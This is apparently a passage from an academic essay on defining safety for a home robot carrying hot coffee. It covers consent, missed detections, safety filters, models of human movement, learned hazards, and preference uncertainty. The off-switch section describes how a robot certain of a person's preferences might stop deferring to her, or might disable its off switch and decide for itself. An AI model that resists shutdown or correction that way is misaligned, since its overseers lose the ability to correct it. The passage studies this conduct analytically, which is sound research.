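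Later work examines whose perspective the car should use to estimate risk. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), recent planners calculate risk only from the car's own perspective, and reducing that risk can increase the risk calculated from another road user's perspective. The paper's planner can switch between the perspectives of all road users. The risk estimates generally differed between perspectives, and the car drove more conservatively when others would find its next move hard to predict. The coffee robot's calculation includes its planned left turn, but the visitor doesn't know about the turn, so a route that the robot calculates to be safe may not be safe if the visitor steps the wrong way.

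### Consent and compensation

The user asked for the coffee, which could justify a higher limit for her than for the visitor, but only if she knows roughly how often the robot scalds people and has a real alternative. If an unsteady woman's only other option is 40 scalds, her consent to the detour's 20 is fairly weak. A small child can't consent at all, and a person with dementia may not be able to. The daughter who bought the robot can accept risks to her own property, but whether she can accept a scald on her mother's behalf is a legal and moral question that the specification's writers shouldn't settle implicitly.

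The user also can't consent for the visitor. Walking into the room is weak evidence of agreement, particularly if the visitor didn't know there was a robot. The simplest remedy is for the robot to say that it is coming past with hot coffee and wait until she has moved or agreed, which gives her some control over the risk. This is a different policy from the three in the table, with its own rate of scalds, and it works only if she can refuse and the robot doesn't treat silence as consent.

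A formal definition of safety can treat consent as a weight, which lowers the importance of harm to people who have agreed, or as an exception, which allows the robot to make someone worse off than she would be without it only if she has accepted that particular risk. The exception seems easier to defend, because a low weight applies to everything that happens to the user, including accidents she did not have in mind when she asked for a coffee.

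Compensation raises a similar problem. Compared with the detour, the direct route gives the user 12 fewer scalds and the visitor 8 more. If a scald is equally bad for both, the user could in principle compensate the visitor and still be better off. The direct route then satisfies what economists call the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, which requires only that the payment be possible, so the visitor may never be paid.

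An actual payment is better, and making the manufacturer liable for it gives them a reason to prevent scalds. But the payment itself doesn't reduce the number of scalds, and it can't make up for a death. If a specification subtracted compensation from harm, a rich manufacturer could get a dangerous robot classed as safe by taking out insurance. It seems better to count the scalds in full and leave the question of who pays to the law.

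### People the robot doesn't see

All these rules assume that the robot has detected everyone present. The average risk that Geisslinger and colleagues use covers only the road users that the car has detected. A pedestrian the car fails to detect adds nothing to the calculated risk, so a trajectory that would hit her may get a low risk score. The only uncertainty in their risk model is about where people will move next, so it leaves out the chance that the sensors have missed someone.

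Misses may not fall evenly on everyone. A low camera angle or a gap in the training images could make a robot worse at detecting small children, people in wheelchairs or someone lying on the floor. Suppose that the coffee robot takes the detour when it sees the visitor and the direct route when it doesn't, and that it misses people in wheelchairs a quarter of the time. The scalds to such a visitor are then

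0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 12 = 6.

That is more than the 4 she would suffer without the robot, so the policy breaks the rule that nobody may be worse off. If 5% of visitors use wheelchairs and the robot always sees the others, the average over all visitors is 4.1. The policy would therefore meet a limit of 5 on the average.

Under the plain sum, the robot's failure to notice the visitor even counts as a safety improvement. The robot takes the quicker, direct route whenever it overlooks the visitor, which reduces the user's scalds from 20 to 17. The visitor's scalds rise from 4 to 6, but the total still falls from 24 to 23. A separate limit for each group avoids this, but only for groups that the writer thought to list, and only if someone has measured how often the robot misses each of them.

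## What is assumed about the physical world and about how people move

Once a robot has detected the visitor, it has to use a model of the world to predict where she will step next, how quickly its own wheels will stop and whether the coffee will stay in the cup. A safety guarantee derived from that model covers only the disturbances, sensor errors and human movements that the model allows.

### What a guarantee covers

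Control engineers usually write the model as a rule for the next state,

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), d(k)), with d(k) in D.

Here x(k) is the state at time step k, and u(k) is the robot's action. The disturbance d(k) stands for everything the robot neither chooses nor predicts exactly, such as a slippery patch of floor, a worn motor or a person's next step. D is the set of disturbances assumed to be possible. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) distinguishes robust guarantees, under which the robot avoids failure for every sequence of disturbances in D, from probabilistic ones, which only require failure to be unlikely enough.

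A robust guarantee depends on which disturbances D contains. Hsu and colleagues point out that some choice of f and D can explain any recorded history. In the extreme case, the disturbance alone determines the next state. That model is never wrong, but no robot is safe under it, because a disturbance could put the coffee in the visitor's lap whatever the robot did. A useful D therefore has to exclude some disturbances.

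The operating conditions should specify what they exclude. Hsu and colleagues take the idea of operating conditions from the driverless car industry, where they cover factors such as weather and road type, and extend it to the behaviour of people nearby. For the coffee robot, the conditions might be a dry, level floor, a cup filled to at least 2 cm below the brim, and nobody moving faster than 1.6 m/s (a brisk walk). The owner can dry the floor and leave room in the cup, but has little control over how visitors walk.

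### Safe sets and the viability kernel

The failure set F contains the states that the robot must never enter, such as those in which it touches someone while moving. A safe set is a set of states outside F within which the robot can remain forever, whatever disturbances from D occur. The largest safe set is the viability kernel, which Hsu and colleagues call the maximal safe set.

In a room where nothing else moves, a robot can stay in a small safe set by standing still. The hard part is finding a safe set large enough for the robot to do its job.

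One can also find unsafe states by working backwards from failure. The backward reachable set for time T contains the states from which disturbances can force a failure at exactly time T, however well the robot acts. The backward reachable tube contains the states from which they can force a failure at or before T. *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022) describes the difference as checking only the end of a trajectory or its whole length. Safety requires the tube, because hitting someone is a failure even if the robot then backs away. Without a time limit, the tube contains every state outside the viability kernel.

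To compute the kernel, engineers first choose a margin ℓ(x), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, that is negative exactly when x is in F. They then define the value

V(x) = max over robot policies, min over disturbances, min over time, of ℓ.

This is the smallest margin that ever occurs if the robot acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as bad as possible. The kernel consists of the states where V is at least 0. The value also satisfies

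V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u, min over d, of V(f(x, u, d)) },

so a program can start with V = ℓ and apply the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing.

For a robot driving towards a wall, the answer is simple. If it moves at speed v, takes time r to react and brakes at rate a, it is in the kernel when its distance from the wall is at least

v·r + v²/(2a).

A robot travelling at 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 s and braking at 2 m/s², needs 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45 m to stop. If it is moving towards the wall at that speed and is 0.40 m away, a collision is already unavoidable.

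Larger problems are much harder to solve exactly. In *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, Christie and Losey (2025) needed more than an hour to solve a game of this kind exactly for two simulated cars, and couldn't solve it for two robot arms, whose state has 26 dimensions. Engineers therefore often approximate V, for instance with a neural network, and the guarantee then also depends on the accuracy of the approximation.

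### A filter around the learned policy

A safety filter can keep a robot in a safe set even if nobody understands the policy that drives it. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, divide such a filter into three parts. A fallback policy tries only to avoid failure, a monitor checks whether the fallback would still work after a proposed action, and an intervention scheme replaces actions that don't pass the check. At each time step, the process is as follows:

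1. The learned policy proposes an action, such as continuing at 1 m/s.
2. The monitor works out which states could follow, given every disturbance in D, and checks whether the fallback could still avoid failure from all of them.
3. If it could, the proposed action goes to the motors unchanged.
4. If it couldn't, the intervention scheme substitutes a safer action, such as the fallback's own choice to brake as hard as possible.

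If the fallback works from the starting state, it works from every later state the robot reaches, because the filter blocks any action that would lead to a state where the fallback fails. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that this result holds for any task policy. It also holds for any fallback, as long as the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback will succeed. A poor fallback confines the robot to a smaller safe set and makes the filter intervene more often. With the best possible fallback, the safe set is the whole viability kernel, and the filter has to intervene only at its edge.

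The proof also requires the person's actions to stay within an assumed set. If they fall outside it, even the filter's fallback may no longer work.

A filter that prevents collisions can cause other kinds of harm. Braking at 2 m/s² tilts the coffee's surface by about 11.5 degrees, which raises it by 8 mm at one edge of an 8 cm wide cup, and sloshing can raise it further. If the cup is nearly full, the emergency stop that protects the visitor from a collision may spill coffee on her. The failure set therefore has to include spills, and the fallback has to brake gently enough to avoid them.

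Intervening only at the last moment also tends to make the correction abrupt. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) studied filters that assist a human driver in motor racing. Its filter, designed to change the driver's actions as little as possible, intervened more smoothly than one that waited until the edge of the safe set. A person carrying coffee would probably also slow down before reaching the visitor.

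### How far away a person has to be

The stopping distance of 0.45 m assumes that the obstacle stays where it is, but a visitor may walk towards the robot while it stops. At 1 m/s the robot needs 0.2 s to react and 0.5 s to brake, or 0.7 s in total. The separation it needs depends on how fast she might walk during that time:

| Assumed speed of the visitor | Robot's stopping distance | Visitor's movement in 0.7 s | Separation needed |
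|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s | 0.45 m | 1.12 m | 1.57 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.45 m | 0.35 m | 0.80 m |

Suppose the direct route leads through a corridor where the robot and the visitor can be at most 1.2 m apart as they pass. In this situation, the robot is not allowed to pass at 1 m/s under the first assumption, but it is under the second.

If the visitor can walk at 1.6 m/s, the second assumption is dangerous. A robot that relies on it doesn't start its emergency stop until she is 0.80 m away. If she is walking straight towards it at 1.6 m/s, they collide 0.31 s later, when the robot is still moving at almost 0.8 m/s.

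Whether the robot can pass also depends on reaction time, braking and speed. Under the first assumption, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 m to the separation. If the robot brakes at only 1 m/s² to avoid spilling the coffee, it needs 0.70 m and 1.2 s to stop. Even a visitor who moves at no more than 0.5 m/s then has to be 1.30 m away, so the robot cannot pass under the second assumption either. But if it keeps the harder braking and slows to 0.74 m/s, it can pass under the first assumption.

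Adding the two distances is a simplification because it assumes that the robot and the visitor move straight at each other. If the robot drives parallel to the wall with the visitor 1.2 m to its side, she can cover at most 1.12 m before it stops, so she can't reach it while it is moving. A filter that tracks directions would let the robot pass, but it would need accurate measurements of position and speed, whereas the sum requires only a distance reading and an assumed top speed.

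None of these distances prevents the visitor from walking into a robot that has already stopped. If F included every contact, and she were free to chase the robot at 1.6 m/s, a robot limited to 1 m/s couldn't escape her in an open room, so its viability kernel would be empty. A specification that assumes the worst about people therefore has to limit F to something the robot can avoid, such as contact while it is moving. For a robot holding hot coffee, this leaves out scalds that happen when someone walks into it after it has stopped.

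### Four models of how people move

The most cautious model assumes that a person may do anything a human body can do. Bajcsy and Fisac defend a version of this model, arguing that an AI system is always uncertain about a person's state of mind and so should stay safe for any conceivable behaviour. The model requires no data about the visitor's habits, only a limit on her speed. That limit can still be too low, as when a child runs at the robot faster than 1.6 m/s. More often the model is too pessimistic. In a simulation by Bajcsy, a robot that planned against a worst-case pedestrian had to leave the area to avoid every place the pedestrian might go. If the coffee robot refuses to enter the corridor and has no other route, the visitor is safe from it, but the user has to fetch her own coffee, which is the most dangerous option for her.

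Probabilistic prediction replaces the limit with a distribution. *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction* (Pandya and Liu, 2022) describes a robot that predicts a person's next position and the spread of its own prediction errors, and allows for errors of up to three standard deviations. Suppose the robot expects the visitor to approach at 0.5 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.15 m/s. It then prepares for 0.95 m/s and needs a separation of about 1.12 m, so it may pass. If the estimated standard deviation is 0.05 m/s higher, at 0.20 m/s, the robot prepares for 1.1 m/s and needs 1.22 m, so it may not pass.

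Pandya and Liu derive a safety probability of at least 99.7%, assuming that the model of the errors is correct and that the robot knows exactly where the person is. This figure comes from a condition on each control step, so it doesn't carry over directly to a whole delivery. If the error model is wrong, the people hurt are probably those who move differently from the people in the data, such as children or people with a limp. Whoever estimated the spread of the errors is then at fault, but this is hard to show because each accident can be attributed to the 0.3% of cases that the specification allowed. Hsu and colleagues warn that a probabilistic assessment can miss rare, extreme events. They consider probabilistic guarantees appropriate for a robot vacuum cleaner but are more doubtful about cars.

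A third approach predicts movement from a person's goals. It assumes noisy rationality, which means that people usually choose actions that serve their goals but sometimes don't:

P(a | x) ∝ exp(β · Q(x, a)).

Q(x, a) measures how well action a serves the person's goal in state x, where the goal is the place they are walking to. If β is high, the robot predicts that the person will head almost straight there, and if β is 0, it treats all their actions as equally likely. Fisac and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the robot treat β as a measure of confidence in its own model and update β by Bayes' rule as it watches the person.

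Bajcsy tested this with pedestrians who unexpectedly walked around a coffee spill that the robot's model didn't include. With β fixed at a high value, the robot did not change course and came dangerously close to the pedestrian. With β fixed at a low value, it made large detours. When it inferred β from the pedestrian's movements, it made only a slight detour. In a hardware test with a small flying robot, a fixed β of 20 led to a collision, while inferring β prevented one when the pedestrian turned unexpectedly.

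The weakness of the method is that the robot becomes cautious only after a person does something its model rated unlikely. Suppose the visitor can either walk straight on, with Q = 0, or step aside into the robot's path, with Q = −1. The robot assigns a 90% probability to β = 5 and 10% to β = 0, which puts the probability of a sidestep at 5.6%. If it prepares only for actions with a probability of at least 10%, it ignores this one. After one sidestep, the probability it assigns to β = 5 falls to 11%, and its estimate for another sidestep rises to 45%. The filter would now leave room for a sidestep, but if the first one brought the visitor within reach of the robot, the update comes too late. The visitor had a good reason to step aside, and the fault lies with the designer, whose model didn't include that reason.

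A fourth model assumes that people behave reasonably. Its best-known form is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for driverless cars that Mobileye published in 2017. A car must stay far enough behind the one in front to stop in time as long as that car brakes no harder than a stated maximum. If every road user follows the rules, nobody collides, and if someone breaks them, the rules can be used to identify who was responsible. In 2022 IEEE published a related standard, IEEE 2846, that sets out which assumptions a safety model has to consider about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. Bajcsy and Fisac similarly let the designer exclude reckless behaviour, such as a person knowingly taking a harmful action.

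This model suits roads, where drivers have to pass a test and traffic law sets out what other people may expect of them. Kitchens have no equivalent rules. A toddler who grabs at the cup breaks the assumption without doing anything wrong, and a person with dementia might do the same. When the model fails, the person hurt is often the one it classifies as responsible.

| Model of people | Typical error | Who is hurt | Who is at fault |
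|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case within physical limits | The robot refuses to do useful work | User | The writer, although the robot causes no accident |
| Probabilistic prediction | Someone moves unlike the people in the data | The person who moves differently | Whoever estimated the distribution |
| Noisy rationality with monitored confidence | The first unexpected movement | A person with a goal or obstacle the robot doesn't know about | The designer of the list of goals and obstacles |
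| Reasonable conduct | Someone breaks the rule | Often the rule-breaker, sometimes a third party | By the rule, the rule-breaker; for a toddler, whoever chose the rule |

### Freezing and adjustable caution

A robot that has to be ready for every movement people could make may stop because it finds no safe path through a crowd. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the freezing robot problem in 2010. They argued that more accurate predictions of where each person would go on their own wouldn't solve it, because a dense crowd can leave no gap even if those predictions are perfect. People get through crowds because they make room for each other, so the robot needs a model of how people respond to it. Hsu and colleagues mention similar behaviour in early driverless cars, which sometimes took the exit ramp because they couldn't establish that merging onto a moderately busy highway was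 safe.

Relying on people to make room introduces a new risk. Bajcsy's lecture slides, *Safety & Uncertainty in Human-Robot Interaction*, show a robot car that assumes the worst and abandons a merge even though the human driver is yielding. In a method by Tian, Sun, Bajcsy and others, the car instead infers whether the driver tends to lead or to follow, and prepares for fewer actions if the driver seems cooperative. When the driver stops behaving as predicted, the car goes back to preparing for all possible actions. Like the inference of β, this method depends on the car noticing the change early enough. It also changes the operating conditions from moment to moment, so a writer who uses it has to specify both the conditions and the rule for changing them.

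Christie and Losey give the designer direct control over how cautious the robot is. Their robot starts from a prediction ŵ of the person's movements over the next few moments and then searches for the worst movements w that satisfy

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ λ.

If λ is 0, the robot relies completely on its prediction, and as λ increases, its assumptions approach those of the worst-case model. In simulations with one to ten people, a higher λ led to fewer collisions but longer paths. In another simulation, the robot assumed that people would ignore, avoid or follow it, and the simulated people did one of the three. Collisions were generally rarest when the assumption was right. Assuming that people would follow it made the robot keep further away from them, but also made it worse at reaching its goal.

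They also tested the method on 24 people who walked around a room and built a Lego tower while a small drone circled them. The drone came within 0.5 m of people significantly less often than it did with an earlier method, which approximates the same kind of game by simpler equations, and it completed about as many circuits. Participants also reported feeling safer with the new method. This is good evidence for the method of calculation, but the study didn't compare different values of λ with real people, so it can't show how high λ should be.

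The form of λ also makes it hard to defend. It limits the total squared deviation over a whole sequence of movements, so λ = 1 could mean one sudden lunge or many small deviations. A visitor can understand and dispute the claim that the robot is ready for anyone walking at up to 1.6 m/s, and the robot can detect when someone exceeds that speed. A bound in physical units therefore seems better for a specification, even if the planner uses something like λ internally. The search also relies on random samples, so it may miss the worst movement within the bound.

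### Which quantities a specification can mention

A rule about the visitor's speed is useless if the robot can't measure speed. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) restricts its rules to a few simple safety readings. Its system, FEARL, divides the policy into two neural networks. The large one takes the camera image and, in most versions, a written instruction, and outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The small one, with two layers of 32 units, uses these numbers and the safety readings to choose the action.

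The small network is simple enough for a verification program to analyse. The program searches for regions of the input space where the small network satisfies every rule for all possible outputs of the large network, so the result holds even when the large network's output is wrong. Outside these certified regions, a shield checks each action and replaces the unsafe ones. The certificate is statistical. In the simulated tasks, the target is 99.99% confidence that the small network violates a rule in at most 0.5% of the certified region.

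For an indoor robot, the readings are 11 distances from a laser scanner, spread over the half-circle in front of it. One rule forbids driving forward when the three central readings are all below 20 cm. For the other tasks, the readings are the robot's position or its position and heading. In simulation, the shield reduced violations to zero in every task:

| Task | Input space certified | Violations without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
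|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D world | 99.4% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor robot, custom network | 78.9% | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

The vision-language-action model's success rate fell by almost 12 percentage points, although the shield changed only 1.13% of its actions. It also needed the most corrections, despite having a larger certified share than the other indoor version. The certified share counts all combinations of readings equally, including many that never occur, so it is of little use for predicting how the robot will perform in a particular home.

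Corsi and colleagues recorded no collisions in 18 runs on a real robot with the shield, and a collision rate of 27.8% without it. The robot reached its goal in 61.1% of runs either way. The difference in collisions is encouraging, but a robot that collided in 15% of runs would have about a 5% chance of completing 18 runs without one.

The certificate shows only that the network obeys the rules. Concluding that this prevents collisions requires further assumptions about the sensors and the surroundings. When the scanner gets no valid reading in some direction, the software on the real robot treats that direction as having 3 m of free space, so the robot could drive into a glass door that returns no reading. At 20 cm, neighbouring laser rays are about 6 cm apart, so a thin chair leg can fit between them. The rules can also forbid all three of the robot's actions (turning left, turning right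 and driving forward) when there are obstacles within 20 cm on both sides, and the robot has no action for stopping.

The rules don't include a model of people either. The simulated indoor robot moves at up to 0.25 m/s and chooses an action every 0.25 s, so a 20 cm margin is more than enough for a wall. A visitor walking at 1.6 m/s covers 40 cm between decisions and can cross the whole margin. Corsi and colleagues leave rules about several agents to future work, along with rules that depend on what an object is, such as not putting a glass near the edge of a table.

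Letting people describe hazards is one way to cover more of them. Bajcsy's slides present a system by Santos, Li and others in which a person tells the robot to avoid a coffee spill. An image-recognition program locates the spill, and the system adds that area to the failure set and updates the safe set, starting from the previous solution to save time. This works only if someone notices and mentions the spill in time and the program recognises it.

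Another way is to learn the failure set from images. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy first train a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how the robot's actions will change it. A classifier learns from labelled examples which latent states are failures. They then compute an approximate value function over latent states instead of positions and speeds, and use it in a safety filter. This lets them specify failures that are hard to write as equations. They applied the method to a robot arm that must not spill the contents of a bag, a problem similar to keeping coffee from sloshing over the edge of a cup.

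Such a filter relies on the assumptions that the camera captures what matters, that the latent state preserves it, that the world model predicts its consequences correctly and that the classifier detects the failure. If the training data contain no spills on people, the classifier may treat coffee on the visitor's arm as harmless. The proof by Bajcsy and Fisac doesn't rule out this error, because it guarantees only that the system avoids states it classifies as failures. Engineers can test a laser scanner's accuracy by measuring a few known distances, but to test a learned failure set they need examples of the hazards that its training data left out.

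## How uncertainty about people's preferences is represented

A robot that can predict exactly where a visitor will step may still be unable to predict whether she will mind a hot cup passing close to her face. Most people would hardly notice it, but someone who has been badly burned might panic. In the schematic definition of safety, the limit on harm has to hold for every u in U, the set of preferences that the definition's writer considers possible. The writer has to decide whether preferences should affect safety at all and, if so, which ones belong in U and whether to assign them probabilities.

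### Fixed floors and personal preferences

A fixed floor is a minimum level of protection that everyone gets, whatever they want. The contact limits in ISO/TS 15066 work this way. An inspector can check a floor without interviewing anyone, and it protects people who can't express a preference, such as infants. It can also be stricter for people with brittle bones, whether or not they mind being pushed. But it doesn't account for a person with an old burn, who can suffer serious harm from a cup that never touches her.

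The opposite approach defines harm entirely by preferences, so an outcome harms a person only if she would have preferred the baseline. This covers panic and lost privacy without anyone listing them. But it sets no minimum level of protection. If the user is impatient enough, a fast robot that often scalds her counts as safe, because she values the time saved more than she minds the scalds. People also get used to bad conditions, as the patient in *Quantifying Harm* did with her drug. And the user may not care what happens to the visitor, which brings back the problem of weighing one person's harm against another's.

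A specification can combine the two. The floor excludes some policies, and learned preferences choose among the rest:

maximise E[u(π)] subject to h(i, π) ≤ δ(i) for every party i.

The writer fixes the harms h and the limits δ in advance, and the robot learns u. The user can then make the robot more careful than these limits require, but not less.

Another way to combine them is strict priority. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use a lexicographic utility, which gives each option a list of numbers, with later numbers counting only if the earlier ones are tied. When they apply it to shutdown commands, the robot compares options first by whether they obey the command, and only then by how well they do the task. An ordinary bonus γ for obeying would also work if γ were larger than anything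 the robot could gain by disobeying. They object that gains add up over many tasks, so no fixed γ is large enough for an unlimited number of them. This objection is weaker for a robot whose possible gains have a known limit.

Strict priority suits shutdown commands, which a robot either obeys or doesn't, but it suits injuries badly because their probability is never zero. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive out for a coffee, since any drive could kill someone. A coffee robot that gave strict priority to minimizing scalds would accept any delay to avoid one scald in a million deliveries. A floor therefore works better as a pass-or-fail limit on the policy.

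A floor with learned preferences above it seems the most defensible of these arrangements. If the robot misjudges what someone wants, the floor still limits the injuries it covers. It doesn't limit harms that its writer left out, such as the panic, so how the robot handles uncertainty about preferences still matters for safety.

### Four ways to represent the uncertainty

Let θ stand for what a person wants, and u(π, θ) for how good policy π is for someone who wants θ.

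| Representation | What the robot stores | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Single best estimate | One value of θ | The highest u for that value |
| Probability distribution | A probability b(θ) for each value | The highest average, Σ b(θ) · u(π, θ) |
| Set of candidates | Possible values of θ without probabilities | The best worst case, or the smallest maximum regret |
| Incomplete preferences | Several utilities that one person holds at once | Excludes an option if another is better by every utility |

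Regret is the difference between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded for the same θ.

Incomplete preferences differ from the other three because the gap is in the user's preferences, not in the robot's knowledge of them. A user may want to stay independent and to be safe, but have no fixed rate at which she would trade one for the other. Further questions can't reveal a rate that doesn't exist, so "I can't say" may be her accurate and final answer.

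In a hypothetical case, a robot's direct route takes a hot cup close to the user's face. There is a 95% probability that she doesn't mind and a 5% probability that it seriously harms her. The robot can ask her first, with a penalty of 2 units for the time and annoyance, and then take whichever route suits her.

| Action | She doesn't mind (95%) | It harms her (5%) | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret |
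|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 10 | −100 | 4.5 | −100 | 107 |
| Detour | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Ask first | 8 | 5 | 7.85 | 5 | 2 |

A robot that acts on a single best estimate of a person's preferences assumes that she doesn't mind the direct route and takes it. A robot that maximises expected value asks her first, as does one that minimises its largest possible regret. A robot that prepares for the worst case takes the detour without asking.

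The probability matters only if the robot chooses by expected value. If p is the probability that the direct route harms her, that route is worth 10 − 110p and asking is worth 8 − 3p. The robot takes the direct route without asking if p is below about 1.9%, asks if p is between that and one third, and takes the detour if p is higher. A writer who chooses this representation therefore has to justify setting p at 1% rather than 3%, or the reverse, and few data sets could settle that for a rare trauma.

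The other two rules avoid probabilities but depend heavily on which candidates are in the set. Suppose the writer adds a user with dementia who doesn't mind the cup but finds questions upsetting, so that asking is worth −5 to her. The largest regret from asking then rises from 2 to 15. As a result, the robot takes the detour, however rare such users are.

If the two columns are instead two utilities that the same woman holds, no option is better than another under both, so the robot can't exclude any. Benavoli and colleagues also consider a stricter rule that keeps only options that are best under at least one utility. That rule would keep the direct route and the detour but exclude asking, which is second best in both columns.

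The figure of −100 is also an assumption. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot which sees only a person's choices can learn how she ranks her options, but not how strongly she prefers one to another. The robot might learn that she prefers the detour without learning that the alternative would be a catastrophe. If the harm were −30 instead of −100, the direct route would have an expected value of 8, and the robot would take it without asking.

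### The assistance game and the off switch

An assistance game is a model in which a human and a robot share one goal that only the human knows. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe the standard version. At each step the human acts, the robot observes the action and updates its probabilities for θ, and then the robot acts. Both receive the same reward,

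R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state and a_H and a_R are the two actions. A solution is the pair of strategies with the highest expected total reward. Since the robot earns more if it knows θ, it has a reason to watch and ask, and the human has a reason to teach it. Finding the best strategies is usually too hard to do while the robot is running, because the program has to plan for every belief about θ that the robot could come to hold.

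Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a small game of this kind. The robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human can switch it off or let it continue. The action is worth U to her, which she knows and the robot doesn't, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0},

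where π(U) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead. If she always allows good actions and stops bad ones, Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad.

In the coffee case, the direct route is the announced action, and the robot takes the detour if she refuses. The direct route is worth 3 more than the detour if she doesn't mind and 107 less if it harms her, an average of −2.5, so a robot that can't ask would take the detour. A robot that can ask gains 3 in the 95% of cases where she doesn't mind, so Δ is 2.85. Subtracting the penalty for asking leaves 0.85, the difference between 7.85 and 7 in the table.

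The result changes if she makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that her probability of allowing the action is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

Here a higher β means she chooses more randomly, the opposite of its meaning in the models of human movement. With β = 3, she would refuse the harmless direct route 27% of the time, and Δ would fall to 2.08, which would leave almost nothing after subtracting the penalty for asking.

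A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from her, so her mistakes can only make things worse. For example, a car that drives an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the general formula is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

π′ measures how strongly her decision depends on U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty and good judgment raise Δ, while confidence in the guess lowers it.

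Making the robot as uncertain as possible, so that it always defers, would be a mistake. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, they note, it might have a reason to disable its off switch, gather the information it needs and then decide for itself.

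### Certainty and forced choices

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the problem as a game of incomplete information, in which chance decides how good the action is and only the human finds out. Benavoli and colleagues consider this more rigorous but object that an irrational human in that model deliberately picks the worse option. In their own version, the human makes ordinary errors when two options are close, and the robot learns her utility from a record of her choices. They prove the following:

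| | Robot is certain of her utility | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She always chooses correctly | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is best |
| She sometimes chooses wrongly | Deferring is never best | Deferring is best if her information outweighs her errors |

A robot that is certain of a person's preferences never defers to her if deferring lowers the payoff at all, even if she never errs. In the coffee case, asking yields 8 instead of 10 if the robot knows that she doesn't mind, and 5 instead of 7 if it knows that she does.

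They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy choices. Robots that used only a single best estimate never deferred, while robots with even rough measures of uncertainty sometimes did. The simulated humans followed the model the theorem assumes, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't test how real people behave. Even so, the results count against using a single best estimate, as a model does when it outputs one score for each option and no measure of its uncertainty.

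Benavoli and colleagues' argument about incomplete preferences concerns how companies collect data. People who rate pairs of answers for an AI system usually have to pick one. If a user can't compare two options, she may choose independence on Monday and safety on Tuesday. The robot will mistake the reversal for an error, and if it is certain of her utility, it will then have a reason not to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that they can't compare the options. With that change, if she chooses rationally, no alternative is better than deferring to her under all of her utilities.

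That claim is weaker than saying that deferring is best. The robot may find that neither route is better than the other and take no action, but it can't stay that way indefinitely while holding a full cup. A specification that uses incomplete preferences needs a default for such cases, which here would be the detour.

The paper's title also overstates its results, which hold within a model of one human and one robot who agree about the facts. If the robot knows that the coffee is hot and the user thinks it is cold, they can want the same thing and still disagree about the route. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that such differences undermine the guarantees.

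### When the robot can't take a hint

A robot can represent its uncertainty correctly and still learn too slowly to be corrected. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac demonstrate this with a human and a robot who take turns placing blocks. The human wants one of two shapes. One of her possible moves fits both shapes, and it is her only good move for the shape she wants. If she wanted the other shape, she would have two equally good moves. A robot that assumes she is simply building, with no thought of signalling, raises its probability for the correct shape from b to at most

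2b / (1 + b).

If b starts below one third, the result stays below one half, so the robot finishes the wrong shape whatever she does.

Something similar could happen with the coffee. Suppose a user who minds the cup passing her face always leans back as it approaches, and one who doesn't mind leans back half the time to make room. If the robot starts with a 0.5% probability that she minds, it raises this to about 1% when she leans back. That is still below the 1.9% threshold, so the robot carries the cup past her face without asking.

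Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve the problem by having the human and robot reason about each other. The robot models a human who just builds, then a robot that learns by watching her, then a human who picks her moves to teach that robot. It interprets the real human's move as if this last human had made it. The ambiguous move then identifies one shape, because someone who wanted the other shape would have used the move that signals it. In the limit of perfectly rational players, a single move reveals the goal with certainty. They prove that this procedure gives the best possible strategies for games in which every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't disadvantage the human. In these games, computing the strategies takes no longer than it would if the robot already knew the goal.

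These conditions are demanding, and the example is a calculation with two shapes that involved no human participants. For finite levels of rationality, the human may also have to be far more precise than the robot, in some cases exponentially so. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the method makes a robot more responsive to human cues even if its model of the human is inaccurate. That may hold for block building, where every move is deliberate. In the living room, a robot using the same reasoning would take leaning back to mean that the user minds and sitting still to mean that they don't. It would then assume it had permission from a user who was asleep or too polite to move. Asking aloud and waiting for an answer is slower but avoids this mistake.

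### A preference that the prior leaves out

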